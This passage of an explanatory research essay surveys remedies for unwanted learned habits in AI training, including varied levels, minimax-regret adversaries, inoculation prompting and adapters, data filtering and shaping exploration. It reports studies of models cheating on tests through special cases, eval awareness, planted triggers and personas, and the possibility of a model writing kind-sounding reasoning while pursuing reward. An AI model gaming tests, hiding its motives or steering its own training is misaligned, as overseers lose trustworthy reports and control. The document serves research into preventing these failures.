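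The variety of training environments could also explain the difference. If Olmo's reinforcement learning covered fewer kinds of environment than o3's, then under the diversity argument Olmo should show less reward-seeking. OpenAI hasn't published the mixture of environments used to train o3, so outsiders can't check this.

Earlier training may matter too. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, whereas Olmo had already been through supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often Olmo wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Such remarks were rare after pretraining, increased with supervised fine-tuning, nearly disappeared after the preference training and returned during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled their frequency in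 an updated version of the 32-billion-parameter model. During this kind of training, Olmo can therefore become more aware of being tested. A model can recognise a test without aiming for a high score, so this doesn't contradict vigji's result.

The method might also have failed to detect reward-seeking in Olmo. Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's parameters on the documents, while vigji's published materials include adapters. These are small sets of parameters added to a network and trained while the original network stays unchanged. Adapters can't be the whole explanation, because Højmark and colleagues used them successfully on gpt-oss-120b, but Olmo may have learned the beliefs less firmly or recalled them less often while writing code. Training a version of Olmo to please its grader would show whether the method can detect reward-seeking in that model.

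Because Olmo is open, researchers could also use it to test the prediction about variety. They could give two copies the same amount of reinforcement learning, one in a few environments and the other in many, and then measure how strongly each favours what its grader rewards. They would need to keep the share of flawed graders the same in both, since a copy trained with more flawed graders could gain more reward by reasoning about how it is graded.

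## What prevents or removes an unwanted habit

A company that discovers that its robot has a habit of driving to red doors could move some of the training parcels or change the instructions the robot receives in training. It could also discard the drives it doesn't want the robot to learn from, or influence which routes the robot tries. These remedies act on different steps in how the habit forms, so how well each one works is also evidence about that step.

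### Moving the coin

When two rules always earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favour either one, so the most direct remedy is to add situations in which they earn different amounts. Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much less likely to run past it in the test, and larger shares helped more. The original levels already varied in their obstacles, but this didn't have the same effect because the coin was always at the end.

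Other games need a larger share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three small maze games on levels sampled at random from a fixed mixture. In the game where the cheese was usually in a corner, and in a version of keys and chests, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing situations. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

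Training removes the door habit faster when the parcel is away from the door in a larger share $\alpha$ of the corridors. Suppose the robot's policy is a mixture of two rules, "always drive to the parcel" and "always drive to the red door". The rules' average rewards differ by $\alpha$. Under the exponential update behind the covariance rule, each unit of training multiplies the odds of parcel-seeking by $e^{\alpha}$. Raising those odds from 1:99 to 99:1 takes about $9.2/\alpha$ units, which is 460 units when $\alpha$ is 2% and 92 when it is 10%.

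When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for much longer in the dish game, it helped only slightly. This suggests that slow selection is not the whole problem, since longer training would make up for a small share if it were.

### Searching for levels where the policy fails

Designers who don't know what the proxy is can't tell which levels to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for levels in which the policy does much worse than it could. A robot that always drives to red doors has a regret of 0 in most corridors and 1 in any corridor where the parcel is elsewhere. If those corridors make up 1% of training, its average regret is only 0.01, but its largest regret is still 1. *Minimax regret* training aims to make the largest regret as small as possible:

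$$\min_\pi\,\max_\theta\; G(\pi,\theta),$$

where $G(\pi,\theta)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$.

The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation within the range of levels available to training. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy can perform optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any mixture of those levels it meets later. The guarantee is weaker when the policy can't observe everything that matters.

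In practice, a second program, the *adversary*, chooses the training levels. A simple version samples new levels, estimates the policy's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates for the policy to practise on. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels and keeps the edited ones with high regret. In the calculation above, the adversary raises $\alpha$ without anyone having to name the proxy.

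The method mostly worked. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version led agents to the cheese when only 1% of the sampled levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret figures succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

The other versions failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because the adversary can't store a level it has never sampled. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but when Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even if the original sample contained no distinguishing levels.

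Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can solve each level. Designers seldom have one, so in practice they estimate regret as the agent's best score in a level minus its recent average there. In keys and chests, the distinguishing levels had few chests, so an agent was unlikely to score highly in them by chance. The estimates for these levels were therefore too low, and the adversary passed over them. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

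The theorem also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but the graders used for language models may not be. If a grader for coding tasks has a flaw, a policy that doesn't cheat falls furthest short of the best possible score on the tasks where cheating raises the score most. An adversary that selects for high regret would then choose those tasks, and training on them would teach the policy to cheat.

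### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers often have training examples in which wanted and unwanted behaviour appear together, and they cannot separate the two. With inoculation prompting, they leave the examples as they are, add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, and remove the instruction when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the trained model almost never used Spanish without the instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals.

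Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The log-odds used earlier to explain transfer can be used to estimate how much less. Suppose the model uses Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, and training continues until it uses Spanish in 99% of its answers to the training prompts. The odds of Spanish have to grow by a factor of about 9,800 without the instruction, but only 5.2 with it. Even if the full 5.2-fold increase carried over to ordinary prompts, the model's use of Spanish on them would rise from 1% to only about 5%.

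This explanation predicts that an instruction works only if it brings out the behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this on insecure code. An instruction stating that the model's code often contained a subtle error prevented most of the emergent misalignment, while a similar instruction that didn't mention errors had no such effect. In another test, they first taught a small Qwen model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The same method worked less well for a character who wrote in capitals.

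Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, tried the method on a planted coincidence. They trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a lower one. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the coincidence. Instructions that named food or shoe size rather than ambiance worked much less well.

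Across the four settings tested, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally prevented more of it after they were used in training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was an untuned Qwen model. None of the instructions made it write code that cheated on tests beforehand, yet using them in training still reduced its cheating. The model was also learning to follow instructions during this training, so the instructions to cheat may have begun to work partway through.

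*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduced the wider misalignment that followed reward hacking by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. This is the largest reported effect in realistic training.

### When the habit moves to another trigger

Inoculation ties the behaviour to a request rather than removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for an unusual format. When later questions asked for that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts brought this rate close to zero in most runs. But the rate was nearly 100% when the instruction was also present at test time.

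The persona also appeared at substantial rates with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction the persona appeared only after very similar prompts. The method also had less effect on general misconduct. Without the instruction, misconduct fell from 11% to 6% of answers, but with it, misconduct rose to 13%.

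A prompt's surface resemblance to the training prompt seems to matter more than its meaning in triggering unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant of inoculation that trains a model to associate bad behaviour with an invented token. Negating the training prompt, or replacing the token with an English synonym, often still produced misconduct.

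Reinforcement learning may produce fewer unwanted habits because the model learns from its own responses. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write false trivia answers, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the request included. When given the same request, 11.6% of its answers to the misalignment questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. They observed no misalignment with harmless or opposite requests. However, Qwen3-32B benefited little from training on its own responses.

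#### Adding a few clean examples

If every training example contains the request, the model has no examples of how to behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, left the request out of some examples. In their data, 5% of the examples showed only the wanted behaviour, and the rest showed both the wanted and unwanted behaviours. They paired the clean examples with many different ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of training, and added the request to all the others.

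In all six setups, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the same clean examples with the request attached helped less, so the varied prompts accounted for part of the improvement. The clean examples serve the same purpose as the moved coins in CoinRun, since they show one behaviour without the other.

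Mistaking contaminated examples for clean ones, and so leaving the request off them, substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while adding the request to clean examples did little harm. Developers who are unsure whether an example is clean should therefore inoculate it.

#### Supplying the behaviour with parameters

Some behaviour can't be brought out by a prompt. A safety-trained model may refuse to produce hate speech, and no model can use a code it has never learned. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter:

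1. They train the adapter on data that shows only the unwanted behaviour.
2. They attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. The unwanted behaviour is already present, so the second adapter has less reason to learn it.
3. They discard the first adapter and keep the second.

In one test, the training answers were French text encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, so the model never saw an ordinary French word. With this method, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher, because the original model couldn't use the cipher on request.

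The basic method also produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than prompting did. But across nine setups it kept less of the wanted behaviour, and the versions that kept more of it were worse at suppressing the unwanted behaviour. The results are too uncertain for Riché and colleagues to say how much better the adapters are overall.

### Deleting the bad examples

If the unwanted behaviour is visible, developers can delete the training examples that contain it. OpenAI removed examples containing creature words, which are easy to find, after it traced the source of the goblin references. Filtering is less reliable when the visible behaviour is only one result of a broader tendency.

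Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case. When they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to use a special case, it cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled up to ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked the data by hand for cheating that an automatic judge had missed, which left 146 honest solutions.

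After fine-tuning on these solutions without the instruction to pass the tests, the model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. Cheating fell when the instruction was kept in the training prompts. The solutions were equally honest in both cases, so the final answers can't explain the difference.

The reasoning before the answers may explain why the model still cheated after training on filtered examples. Half of the examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered adding special cases for the incorrect tests before deciding to write the correct program first. The filter had removed cheating but left reasoning about how to satisfy the tests, which the instruction had made more common. Training without the instruction taught the model to reason this way by default, which sometimes led it to cheat on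 new problems.

Inoculation adds a request for bad behaviour to training examples that show it, so the model has less reason to change in general. Azarbal and colleagues did the reverse. They took good examples that a request had influenced and removed the request, which made its influence look like the model's normal way of working.

Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no obvious sign of it. This works best between copies of the same model, so Azarbal and colleagues tested the explanation by training other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, but every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction kept. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to be the whole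 explanation, though the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

The results may go in different directions because the examples both encourage a model to think about tests and discourage it from acting on those thoughts. A model that already thinks about tests a great deal would learn little from the reasoning and more from the honest answers. Several readers suggested testing this by training on the answers without the reasoning, but the published experiments don't include that test.

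The evidence comes from one kind of programming task and a small dataset, and Azarbal and colleagues say the mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models cheat today. The finding is still a warning for developers who reuse a model's outputs as training data after checking only the final answers. A better filter would also check the reasoning, though it might miss another trait that accompanies the cheating.

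Another option is to train the model on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. The rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%, when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Later training therefore removed most of the behaviour in this case, but testing with only the standard questions would miss the small amount that remained.

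### Influencing what the policy tries

The remedies described so far change the situations, the prompts or the data. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes intervening earlier, by shaping what a model tries before reward strengthens any of it. It distinguishes exploring *actions*, such as different ways to repair a program, from exploring *motivations*, which are the model's reasons for acting and how it represents itself as it acts. For example, a model might find a flaw in a test while trying to help in a confusing situation, or while looking for something to exploit. Both rollouts could contain the same program and earn the same reward.

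The argument is that developers can fairly easily favour one motivation over another when both earn the same reward, because training then creates no pressure to get round their choice. Forbidding a high-scoring action does create that pressure, since breaking the ban would raise the reward.

The covariance rule partly supports this, since a motivation that starts ahead of an equally rewarded one stays ahead. But if the unwanted motivation earns more reward, a lower starting share only delays its takeover. For example, if it scores 0.5 higher on average, cutting its starting odds by a factor of 100 delays the takeover by $\ln(100)/0.5\approx 9$ units of training.

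Developers could influence exploration by using prompts, discarding rollouts with suspicious reasoning, adjusting the network's internal signals, or giving the model a way to report a flawed task. The evidence that these methods would help is indirect. Inoculation during reinforcement learning can change how a model behaves elsewhere even when it cheats just as much in training, which suggests that the apparent reason for an action affects what the model learns from it. The results of Azarbal and colleagues also suggest this.

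The post calls this evidence suggestive because no experiment has changed the explored motivations while keeping the explored actions fixed. The two are difficult to separate. A prompt that permits cheating may change how a model represents its own cheating, but it can also make the model try cheating more often. Riché and colleagues list this increase as a known drawback of inoculation in reinforcement learning.

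It is also unclear whether these methods would change the computations that drive behaviour or only how the model describes its motives. Under strong pressure, a model might learn to write reasoning that sounds kind and then do whatever scores best. The post adds that a sufficiently capable model could control its own exploration and so influence how training changes it.

### Suspecting the right correlation

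All these remedies require someone to suspect what the policy has learned, or a method that can find it. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they already thought its position might matter. A filter needs a description of what to delete, and an inoculation adapter needs examples of the behaviour it should absorb. Wichers and colleagues note a similar limitation of inoculation prompting, which requires developers to describe the unwanted behaviour before training begins.

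The description doesn't always have to be exact. Tan and colleagues trained a model on code that was insecure only when the user's message contained a secret trigger. Telling the model that it had an unusual behaviour whenever a message contained an unusual token greatly weakened the trigger, even though the instruction named neither the behaviour nor the token. Telling it only that training would give it an unusual behaviour was much less effective, so someone still had to suspect that there was a trigger.

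Minimax regret does not require such suspicion, but the available levels must include some that reveal the habit, and developers need a sound reward and a good estimate of the best possible score. A reader of the post on exploration suggested another way to search. During reinforcement learning, developers would direct any changes to the model's persona into a separate set of parameters, which they could discard after training. They would record which training tasks produced the largest changes and inspect those tasks for flaws. Nobody has reported trying this, and it would find only habits that involve the persona, so it would probably miss a habit like the one involving the red door.

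A remedy that only partly works can make a habit harder to find, because developers would test the cue that still triggers it only if they already suspected that cue.
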